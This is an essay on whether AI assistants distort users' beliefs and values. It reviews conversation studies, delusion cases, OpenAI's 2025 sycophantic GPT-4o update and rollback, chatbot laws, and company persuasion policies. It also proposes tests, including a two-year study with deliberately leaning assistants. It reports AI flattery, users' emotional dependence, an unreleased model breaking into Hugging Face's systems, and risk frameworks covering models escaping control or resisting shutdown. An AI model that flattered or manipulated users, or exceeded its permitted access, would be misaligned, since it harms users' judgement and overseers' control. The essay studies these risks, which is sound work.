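Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software. It was also more common when people were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant or dependent on it. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence came from people who seemed to have no other support.

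Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample where the assistant had clearly replaced someone's moral judgement with one they didn't share. This result bears most directly on value corruption, but it is weak evidence that the problem is absent, because their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

The grading is also rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could have confused many moderate cases with severe ones. The data came from one company's assistant, and another model from the same company did the grading.

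In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, people gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, including those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave much lower ratings when they showed signs of regret. This is the kind of feedback Williams and colleagues warned about, because people can complain only about harm they notice.

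Among these rated conversations, the share with potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or complaints about simple mistakes may have become rarer as the model improved, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

### Reports of delusions

Some of the most alarming accounts describe people whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with chatbots. Several have led to court cases, and OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* says that a court has combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. These cases may establish what happened to particular people, but they can't show how common such harm is.

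Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbots that took on mystical characters, known as "Spiral personas", and users who posted messages on the characters' behalf. Users also shared texts called seeds and spores, which could bring out a similar character in another chatbot. Lopez thought the strongest predictors of involvement were psychedelic and heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But those involved also included grandmothers, teenagers and successful software developers.

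Many of them seemed energised and hopeful. Lopez considered writing that most cases were harmless but couldn't honestly say so, and thought the chatbots had given many of these people an inflated sense of their own importance. On Ammann's account of legitimate change, it would matter how freely they could have stopped, and on the reflection standard, what they thought after the conversations ended.

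Lopez's evidence can't show how common this kind of influence is. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes, in the first person, a search through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for people whom AI had influenced. This search misses people who don't post in public, and some of those who do may be playing a game. The word "parasite" also doesn't explain much by itself. *Persona Parasitology* notes that the language has so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what the comparison would predict.

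### OpenAI's figures

According to figures OpenAI published in October 2025, reported by Platformer, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

These are counts of people who showed signs of trouble, whatever the cause. Some people would have psychotic or manic episodes in any given week even without chatbots, and many of them now use ChatGPT. To find out whether ChatGPT makes such episodes more common, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. The figures also come from the company, and they omit users who never mention their beliefs to ChatGPT.

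OpenAI also reported large improvements. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that, in automated tests of conversations about psychosis and mania, a new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. For emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50 to 97 per cent. Clinicians who judged the answers found a smaller improvement, with 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers on psychosis and mania, according to DIGIT. Better answers also do not necessarily mean better outcomes for the people who read them.

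OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards need strengthening. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distorted beliefs usually grew as a conversation went on, and their severe examples often ran to dozens of exchanges. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study, by contrast, averaged fewer than four exchanges on each topic.

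### How to read the low rates

Someone who thinks the human safety problem is overstated can make a good case from this evidence. Severe distortion is rare, most conversations concern work or other practical matters, and assistants seem to help with the average decision. Developers can also reduce bad answers once they look for them. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Human advice isn't neutral either. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, but people often take their quarrels to friends, who may side with them as readily as a chatbot does.

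The case for concern starts with how widely people use AI assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and that several rivals claimed hundreds of millions each, so assistants probably have more than a billion users in total. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs if its rate matched Claude's.

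A rate per conversation is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk. If each conversation had an independent 0.076 per cent chance of being severe, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week (520 a year) would have at least one severe conversation in a year. But if the severe conversations all came from a few troubled people, nearly everyone would have none. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the risk is so much higher for vulnerable people and personal topics. Sharma and colleagues couldn't check this because they examined each conversation separately.

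Slow changes would be even harder to find. Suppose a woman talks to her assistant about her husband once a week. Each time, it listens to her side, tells her that her frustration makes sense, and suggests something reasonable to say to him. A grader would probably rate every conversation as harmless or only mildly sycophantic, and she would not appear in OpenAI's figures. The results of these studies would be the same whether, after two years, she thought much less of her husband than she otherwise would have or the advice had saved the marriage.

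## Whether institutions can correct as fast as AI influence spreads

If an assistant were slowly turning thousands of people against their spouses, someone would have to notice before anyone could correct it. Defenders of self-correction argue that open societies eventually notice and reverse such errors. Whether they do so soon enough depends on how fast the influence spreads.

### Four stages of correction

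Correcting a harm takes four stages: the harm begins, someone detects it, the people in charge accept that it is real, and a remedy takes effect.

Gradual harms have no clear starting date, and at first they may be too small for anyone to find. Once they grow, detecting them depends on who has the data and whether the people affected complain. People will complain within hours about an assistant that gives wrong train times, but they will thank one that flatters them. Whether an institution accepts that a harm exists depends on its interests as well as the evidence, and a company may know about a harm for years before admitting it. How long the remedy takes depends on who controls it. An AI company can replace a model in a day, while a legislature has to draft, debate and pass a law, and usually gives companies time to comply.

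### A toy model of delay

In this toy model, an influence starts at a level of 1 and keeps doubling until the remedy takes effect. If the total delay is D and the doubling time is d, the influence reaches 2^(D/d). With a two-year delay, an influence that doubles every year grows to 4 times its starting level, and one that doubles every four months grows to 64 times. The total delay is the sum of the delays at each stage, so saving four months at any stage halves the final level in the faster case.

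Influence can't keep doubling for long, because the number of people is limited. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 900 million by February 2026, so its audience was doubling roughly once a year. Three more doublings would include most people alive. An assistant's influence could grow faster than its audience if it became more persuasive or people relied on it more, but assuming a four-month doubling time is still pessimistic.

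Delay matters less if the harm can be reversed. People's opinions mostly drift back after a single conversation with a chatbot, so much of a slanted model's effect might fade if a company withdrew it after two years. People would still have been harmed during those years, but society could end up roughly where it would have been without the model.

If an influence can become permanent, the delay can determine whether a remedy works at all. Suppose an influence becomes permanent at 10 times its starting level, perhaps because those who benefit from it can then block any new law. An influence that doubles every year takes about 40 months to reach that level, so a remedy after 24 months arrives 16 months before the deadline. One that doubles every four months takes about 13 months, so the same remedy arrives 11 months too late.

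### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI once went through all four stages in less than a week. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

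This was possible because one company controlled the model and had kept the old version. The change was also sudden enough to notice. If the model had become slightly more flattering every month, users would have had no clear before and after to compare.

OpenAI had also missed a chance to catch the problem before release. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured flattery. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was meant to reveal faults, but this one probably made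 users like the model more. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over such problems even when the measurements look good.

Removing GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI dropped the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Other companies could still use it in their software.

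OpenAI cited low use and better replacements, not flattery, as its reasons for retiring the model, so the retirement counts only loosely as a correction. Some of the protesters also had ordinary reasons for wanting the model back, such as its help with creative work. But the protest delayed the retirement, and OpenAI says the protesters' feedback directly shaped later models. People who have come to like an AI's influence can both delay a remedy and change what it is.

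### Laws on companion chatbots and manipulation

Legislators have acted more slowly than OpenAI, though quickly for legislators. A California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots on 30 January 2025, according to *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The governor approved the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

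California's law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social needs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. No case under the law seems to have made the news yet. Operators' annual reports to the state don't begin until 2027, as Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) explains, so evidence about whether the law works will come even later.

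Other officials had accepted there was a problem by early 2026. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* reports that 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, had warned that "sycophantic and delusional" answers might break consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry.

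On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a stricter law that replaces the rules for minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. By default, the law limits children to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators whose chatbots are open to children must also assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed version, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. These assessments could find risks before they cause harm, if the assessors know what to look for.

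China moved faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The final version appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that the rules forbid companies from emotionally manipulating people into irrational decisions and ban content that induces emotional dependency. Companies must give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a warning when they appear dependent.

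By the time China's rules on AI companion bots took effect, the big Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The fines are small, up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) for serious harm. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* reports that regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or close it. A large company has much more reason to fear those penalties than the fines.

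The same rules forbid content that endangers national security and require training data to align with "core values", according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*. A government that can change how chatbots influence people in under seven months can also use them to spread its own values, and Chinese citizens can't vote it out if they object. So the speed of regulation is a poor measure of a society's ability to correct itself unless people can also correct the government.

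The European Union tried to act in advance. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The final text bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines followed in August. A general ban saves time because legislators don't have to pass a new law for each new product. But a regulator still has to show that a technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, so much of the delay shifts from passing laws to detecting violations.

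The Californian and Chinese laws mostly concern harms that a parent or doctor could recognise, such as suicide, dependency and overuse by children. China's rules exempt work assistants and question-answering services unless they involve continuous emotional interaction. Dai's honest assistant probably breaks none of these laws.

### The comparison with social media

Correction took far longer with social media. Facebook opened in 2004 and Instagram in 2010. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that their parent company, now Meta, knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. A group of 29 states sued Meta in 2023 (*Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), and the trial began in August 2026.

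Meta denied the allegations but settled in the second week. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, lock them out between midnight and six in the morning, and accept an independent auditor. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the judge approved the deal within hours of its filing.

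Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company's own studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than it admitted in public. If he is right, Meta detected much of the harm early, and most of the delay came afterward, in getting the company to accept a remedy.

The remedy is also limited to the United States, and most of it lasts ten years. In *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026) report Béjar's objection that the remedy lets Meta define harm. A study of phone data from 1,803 young people estimated that the two-hour limit would affect only 7.7 per cent of teenagers if it covered Meta's apps alone. naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną* reports that this would rise to 63.1 per cent if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopted the same limit. These estimates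 are based on past use, and teenagers may find ways round the rules. Some of the settlement's terms become stricter if the other companies join.

The table applies the toy model to these cases. For all but the GPT-4o update, nobody can date the start of the harm, so the delay is measured from the first public step towards a remedy and is shorter than the real one.

| Case | Start and end | Delay | Growth if influence doubles yearly | Growth if it doubles every four months |
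|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Release to rollback, April 2025 | 5 days | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| China's rules | Draft to force, December 2025 to July 2026 | 6.5 months | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| California's first law | Proposal to force, January 2025 to January 2026 | 11 months | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| EU ban | Proposal to force, April 2021 to February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | 14 times | 2,600 times |
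| Meta settlement | Press reports to settlement, 2021 to 2026 | About 5 years | 32 times | 33,000 times |

The last figure is impossible for an influence that began with a million people, because 33,000-fold growth would exceed the world's population. A fast-spreading influence would therefore have reached everyone it was ever going to reach long before the remedy arrived.

The chatbot laws are good evidence that societies can correct themselves. California and China acted within a year of the first formal proposal, perhaps partly because legislators had learned from social media what to expect. But suicide and dependency are easier to recognise than a gradual change in what adults value, and the laws' effects are still unknown.

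### Why AI may widen the gap

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that institutions will keep up. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he accepts that people will spend more on safety as they use AI for more important tasks, but argues that AI is improving faster than markets and other human systems can adapt.

Barak's example is aviation. About one in 16 million commercial flights now has a fatal accident, but the industry needed 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100, halving the rate about every seven and a half years. Airlines could also measure success simply by whether the plane landed safely. Barak points out that general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, so no single measure will do. He was writing about technical ways to prevent large-scale harm, but the argument is at least as strong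 for value corruption, which has no agreed measure.

Even an undisputed problem can go unfixed for decades after its discovery. Computer scientists knew by 1996 that MD5, a method of checking whether anyone has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and Barak says that many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. People wouldn't think or learn ten times faster, so it would be like living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

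Some delays are written into law. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice. Even if an AI prepared the papers overnight, the notice period would still apply.

Some writers use "epistemic disruption" to mean AI's effects on how people and societies reason. One danger is that AI could help someone search for ideologies that spread well whether or not they are true, including ones that teach believers to explain away contrary evidence. Practical consequences have often limited false beliefs, as when a village with wrong ideas about farming went hungry, but those limits may weaken if AI does the work people need to survive. People might also respond to AI persuasion by distrusting every argument, including accurate warnings.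 Such ideologies and such distrust would slow correction mainly by making people less likely to accept that a correction is right.

Much of this depends on very rapid progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. But even without rapid progress, a company can change a popular assistant for hundreds of millions of people in two days.

### Why AI may narrow the gap

AI can also speed up correction, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its overall effect on reasoning to be positive. It has already made detection faster. Sharma and colleagues used models to read 1.5 million conversations for signs of distorted judgement. At a minute per conversation, this would take one person about twelve years of full-time work.

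Barak thinks such detection matters more than having a model refuse dangerous requests, because someone who is refused can try elsewhere. A company can also investigate suspicious conversations without interrupting them. This avoids the main drawback of the wardens in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, which was that they discouraged some people from taking honest advice. But investigating conversations reduces privacy, and Barak warns that AI monitoring could make it much easier for governments to watch and control people.

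MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will also speed up public argument. On the social network X, "community notes" add context to misleading posts, and AI could supply it sooner. It could also point out subtle manipulation, including by other AI systems, and discuss a complicated question for as long as someone wanted. AI advisers could predict the effects of a proposed law or identify old laws to repeal. An adviser that forecasts well might earn trust that carries over to questions nobody can check. Extending trust this way is doubtful, because a system that predicts inflation accurately may still be bad at moral philosophy.

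How much these tools would help depends on which stage causes the delay. Suppose detection takes nine months, acceptance nine and the remedy six. If AI made detection ten times faster, the total delay would fall from 24 months to about 16. An influence that doubles every four months would then be about 16 times larger when the remedy arrived, instead of 64. Limiting it to 4 times would require a total delay of eight months, so acceptance and the remedy would also have to become much faster.

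Some of that work can happen in advance, as the European ban shows. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend training officials to use AI before a crisis and giving them secure access to powerful models. They also expect competition to favour honest AI, because they assume users will prefer it. OpenAI's trial users are evidence against this, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an extra-flattering chatbot less than an ordinary one.

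### When the people correcting AI depend on it

Regulators, journalists and AI companies' reviewers increasingly have reason to use AI to sort complaints and summarise evidence. If they use the system they are investigating, its faults may affect what they find. Suppose ten analysts each have a one-in-five chance of noticing that a popular assistant gives slanted advice. If they work independently, all ten will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. If they all rely on that assistant's summary of the evidence, they will notice or miss the fault together, and the chance that all ten miss it rises to 80 per cent.

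Flattery from AI advisers could also delay officials' acceptance that AI influence is a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty and shared ideology, and that an AI adviser could be similarly biased towards confirming its user's beliefs. A minister who suspects that complaints about chatbots are exaggerated might ask her assistant and be told that she is probably right. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to set standards early for how AI advisers behave, such as encouraging users to question their own views. But ministers who can choose between AI advisers may not choose one that challenges them.

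Giving officials better AI sooner can therefore make them more dependent on the systems they oversee. They could reduce this risk by comparing models from several developers, keeping old versions, and testing each model on cases where they already know the answer. These checks would catch faults limited to one company's models, but would be less useful against faults that many models share because developers trained them on similar text and human ratings.

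Officials also need some people who can judge an AI without relying on it. OpenAI's expert testers could do this with the new GPT-4o because they had earlier versions to compare it with. Testers who had used flattering assistants all their lives might not have noticed anything strange.

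## Observations that would tell the positions apart

Dai has asked for research that would develop the idea of human safety problems or give evidence of how serious they are. So far, people arguing about this have mostly offered guesses, but their positions imply predictions that researchers could check.

If Dai is right, AI's influence on what people value should build up over months of use and grow stronger as models improve. Warnings that worked against weaker models should fail against stronger ones. People who rely on different assistants should develop increasingly different values and be content with them.

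His critics' predictions depend on which reply they favour. If human judgement is sound, persuasiveness should level off as models improve, and persuasion should mostly change beliefs about facts. If societies correct themselves, individuals may still go wrong, but remedies should arrive before much harm spreads. If people can learn resistance, those who have been warned should be no more susceptible to next year's model than to this year's. Leaving the problem to future people works only if values change little in the meantime. If companies and governments are to blame, harmful influence should shrink when the law removes their incentives for it.

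### Claims that no observation could settle

How broadly to define "alignment" is a choice about language, so Christiano could keep his definition whatever experiments found. But evidence about the size of value drift would bear on his guess that work on it is ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. No experiment can show whether engineers are entitled to judge Ruth's devotion, or whether a basic value can be wrong at all. Someone who thinks basic values can't be wrong could accept every finding that AI changes values and still deny that any of the changes was a mistake.

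Other claims can be tested, but either side can explain away an unwelcome result. Dai can say that a small effect will grow with stronger AI, and a critic can say that people will adapt to a large one. Either answer might be correct, so both sides should say in advance which results, from which models, would change their minds.

### Seven indicators

| What to measure | Who could measure it | Result that favours Dai | Result that favours his critics |
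|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect of each new model | AI companies and government testers | It keeps rising at a fixed length | It levels off near that of the best human persuaders |
| Effect of repeated conversations over months | University researchers | It is still growing after a year | It levels off early or fades |
| Movement that remains after a warning | University researchers | It grows with each new model | It stays level or falls |
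| Choices between outcomes whose effects people know | Economists and psychologists | The choices change | Only beliefs about facts change |
| Spread of opinion among heavy users | Survey teams with access to usage records | It narrows around the assistant's own views | It doesn't narrow, or does so only where answers improve |
| Time from harm to remedy | Regulators, courts and journalists | Influence spreads widely first | Remedies arrive while influence is still small |
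| Conclusions of groups with different AI advisers | University researchers | Each group stays near its adviser's view | The groups converge |

Newer models may do better on the same persuasion test simply because they write more. AI lost its lead over elite debaters when researchers limited its length and speed. Testers should therefore test each model both with no length limit and at a fixed length. If scores rise only when length is unlimited, that would mean persuaders have a more productive tool. A rise at a fixed length would be more worrying, because it would suggest that models are getting better at choosing what to say. Testers should also retest one old model every year, in case the public has become easier or harder to persuade.

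Researchers need to measure the effect of repeated conversations every month. The shift in people's views should level off within a few months if they become used to an assistant's arguments, but speed up if trust makes each conversation more persuasive than the last.

Researchers could test warnings by giving people the same warning before they talk with models from several generations. Each round could include an honest chatbot, to check whether the warning makes people suspicious in general.

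Changes in values are harder to separate from changes in belief, but conditional questions can help. One example is the man whose support for a higher minimum wage grew after a chatbot told him that it would eliminate few jobs. Before and after the conversation, researchers could ask whether he would support the increase if it eliminated no jobs, 10,000 jobs or 100,000 jobs. If only his beliefs have changed, these answers should stay the same. If he now accepts the loss of 100,000 jobs when he previously refused, he has probably come to care less about unemployment or more about low pay. Researchers could check this by having people divide real money between causes after learning exactly what each would do with it.

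A national survey could miss the narrowing of opinion. For example, half of a country might use one assistant and half another, with opinions in both halves starting at an average of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 11.2. A few years later, the first half might average 40 and the second 60, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. The national variance (the square of the standard deviation) would be 5² within the halves plus 10² between them, or 125, so the national standard deviation would still be 11.2. The survey would show the same average and spread as before, although people within each half had become much more alike. Researchers therefore need to know which assistant people use and how often. They also need to assign some of that use at random, because people may pick an assistant that already suits them.

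People who learn the same true facts should agree more, so a narrower range of views isn't always bad. Narrowing would support Dai if it were on moral questions and towards whatever position the assistant happens to favour.

Investigators would have to date each stage of correction to measure the delay before a remedy, then compare that delay with how quickly the influence spread. The earliest evidence of a harm is usually in company files, which is why trials such as Meta's are valuable.

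The test with different advisers bears most directly on the dispute about whether human values have a broad basin of attraction. Several groups would discuss the same moral questions for weeks, each with an AI adviser that starts from a different view. If the groups reach similar conclusions, the advisers' starting views matter less than Dai fears. Advisers from different companies may share biases, so researchers would have to give them opposing views and include groups with no AI.

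### How AI companies treat persuasion

AI companies already use tests of dangerous abilities to decide when a model needs more safeguards. In the first version of its rules for severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own, and graded each from low to critical.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk has to meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), and something people couldn't already cause without advanced AI. It must also be either immediate or practically impossible to undo, and testers must be able to measure the ability that creates the risk. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It also left persuasion out of a second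 list, for risks that don't meet the criteria but need more research.

This decision is poor evidence that the human safety problem is small, because the problem could fail OpenAI's test even if Dai is right about everything. A gradual change in what millions of people value might kill nobody directly, do no quantifiable financial damage, and never produce a sudden disaster. It could meet the last criterion if it led to lock-in, but it would still be hard to measure.

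OpenAI said it would continue to study how models persuade people and form relationships with them, investigate influence operations, and forbid the use of its products for political campaigning. It also argued that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which is close to the political reply. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, similarly told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

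Persuasion partly returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, with election interference and influence operations as examples. OpenAI divides the other three risks into tiers by model capability, but has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to it exploratory. It thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, which investigators can trace through suspicious accounts. Monitoring would work less well for an assistant that slowly changes its users' values, because nobody would be misusing the assistant.

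In August 2026, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its main framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another was close to a critical level of hacking ability. The announced changes included stronger monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No finished version seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will track persuasion again. In November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve their freedom and control, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Persuasion matters to that aim because people can keep formal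 control of an AI even after it has shaped what they want.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company told Axios that it was tracking models' ability to manipulate people and had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

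Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps its threshold for manipulation but still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The April 2026 version, the fourth since May 2024 according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, added lower warning levels for weapons and for models that escape human control, but none for manipulation.

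Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so stricter security isn't worth the harm to innovation. Both claims are central to the dispute over self-correction, so measuring delay and resistance to stronger models would test the company's policy as well as Dai's theory.

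The threshold covers only misuse, where somebody uses the model to cause harm, so Dai's honest assistant could pass any test based on it. Google DeepMind may also consider whether rival models have the same ability with weaker safeguards, since releasing one more would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if several companies' assistants became equally persuasive at about the same time, each company could conclude that its own added little risk.

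Companies already publish long safety reports on new models, such as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). If those reports always included results from the same persuasion test, outsiders could see how quickly the models' persuasive effect was growing.

### Why satisfied users prove little

Researchers usually find out whether a product has harmed people partly by asking them. This doesn't work well for value corruption, because someone whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values. Both Dai and his critics would expect users to say they are happy with their assistant, so those reports don't help decide between the two positions.

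A user's saying he is satisfied may be poor evidence that an assistant has not corrupted his values. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has. If 90 per cent of corrupted users and 90 per cent of other users say they are satisfied, his saying so leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If 95 per cent of corrupted users say they are satisfied, because the assistant flatters them, but only 80 per cent of the others do, his saying so raises the chance to about 12 per cent.

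Researchers could record people's judgements before an assistant has a chance to influence them. A woman who talks to her assistant about her husband every week could write down, before she starts, what she values in her marriage and what would justify leaving. But she may be wrong when she writes it, perhaps because she has learned to put up with bad treatment, and researchers relying on the record would then count an improvement as damage. It would be more useful to record how she wants to make up her mind. She might write that she wants to hear her husband's side and talk to a friend first. Researchers could check whether she did, without deciding whether she should have left.

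Comparing people who use an AI assistant with similar people who don't shows what the assistant caused. If 100 of 1,000 people who use one for marital advice separate within two years, compared with 60 of 1,000 similar people who don't, the assistant probably caused about 40 additional separations. But the comparison can't show whether those separations were mistakes. People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find, and those who agree to avoid it will still hear its advice from friends, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

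Researchers could also wait to see whether people regret their decisions, which lets those people judge what went wrong. Some people in Anthropic's study sent messages that Claude had written for them and soon regretted it. But the most thorough corruption would cause no regret, and people also regret good decisions that turn out badly. Regret would be better evidence if the woman spent a month without the assistant, learned what it had left out, and then looked back at her decision.

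The evidence of corruption would be strong if she had changed in a way that her earlier record ruled out, people in the control group hadn't, and she rejected the change after a month away. A change that her earlier self would have rejected, but that she still approves of later, is harder to judge because she might be either a sincere convert or something like a contented cult member.

### A study with two opposed assistants

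Researchers can learn more from this case by using two assistants that lean in opposite directions. Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same average view at the start. If one group then moves up the scale and the other moves down, at least one assistant has led people away from the right answer, and researchers can know this without knowing which one. If both groups are equally satisfied, their satisfaction doesn't show whether the change was good.

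The proposed study could start from a design that Google DeepMind (2026) used. Its researchers measured participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or no AI. They then measured attitudes again, observed behaviour, and told participants what the study had been about. The proposed study would last two years and measure people's views on how much more they should care about family and friends than about strangers. Reasonable people disagree about this question of value, most have no party line to follow on it, and it affects how they spend money and time.

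| Group | People | Source of advice for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1,500 | Books, websites and other people |
| Ordinary assistant | 1,500 | A popular model with its usual settings |
| Family-leaning assistant | 1,500 | The same model, with instructions to give more weight to duties to family and friends |
| Stranger-leaning assistant | 1,500 | The same model, with instructions to give more weight to the needs of strangers |

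Every participant would spend half an hour a week on moral questions, some from their own lives and some set by the researchers. The leaning assistants would have to be truthful, answer any question, and give the other side's case when asked, so that they resembled Dai's honest assistant rather than a con man. Half of each leaning group would get a short warning and monthly reminders. Participants would agree in advance to a study in which some assistants lean one way. The researchers would exclude anyone in a crisis, and an independent panel could stop the study.

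After twelve months of use, all participants would spend a month without any assistant. The researchers would then tell participants which way their assistant had leaned and show them examples. A random half of each group would also join four discussions with people from the other groups. The final survey would come two years after the start.

The main outcome would be how participants divide £100 every three months between a friend or relative they had named and a charity for strangers, after learning what the money would do in each case. The researchers would carry out a random tenth of these choices. They would also ask conditional questions, compare participants' answers with what they wrote at the start, and ask a close friend who didn't know the participant's group whether the participant had changed. After the month's break and again at the end, participants would say whether they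 approved of any change in themselves.

If 30 per cent dropped out, 1,050 people would remain in each group. If the standard deviation were £25, the study would then have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a £3 gap between the two leaning groups.

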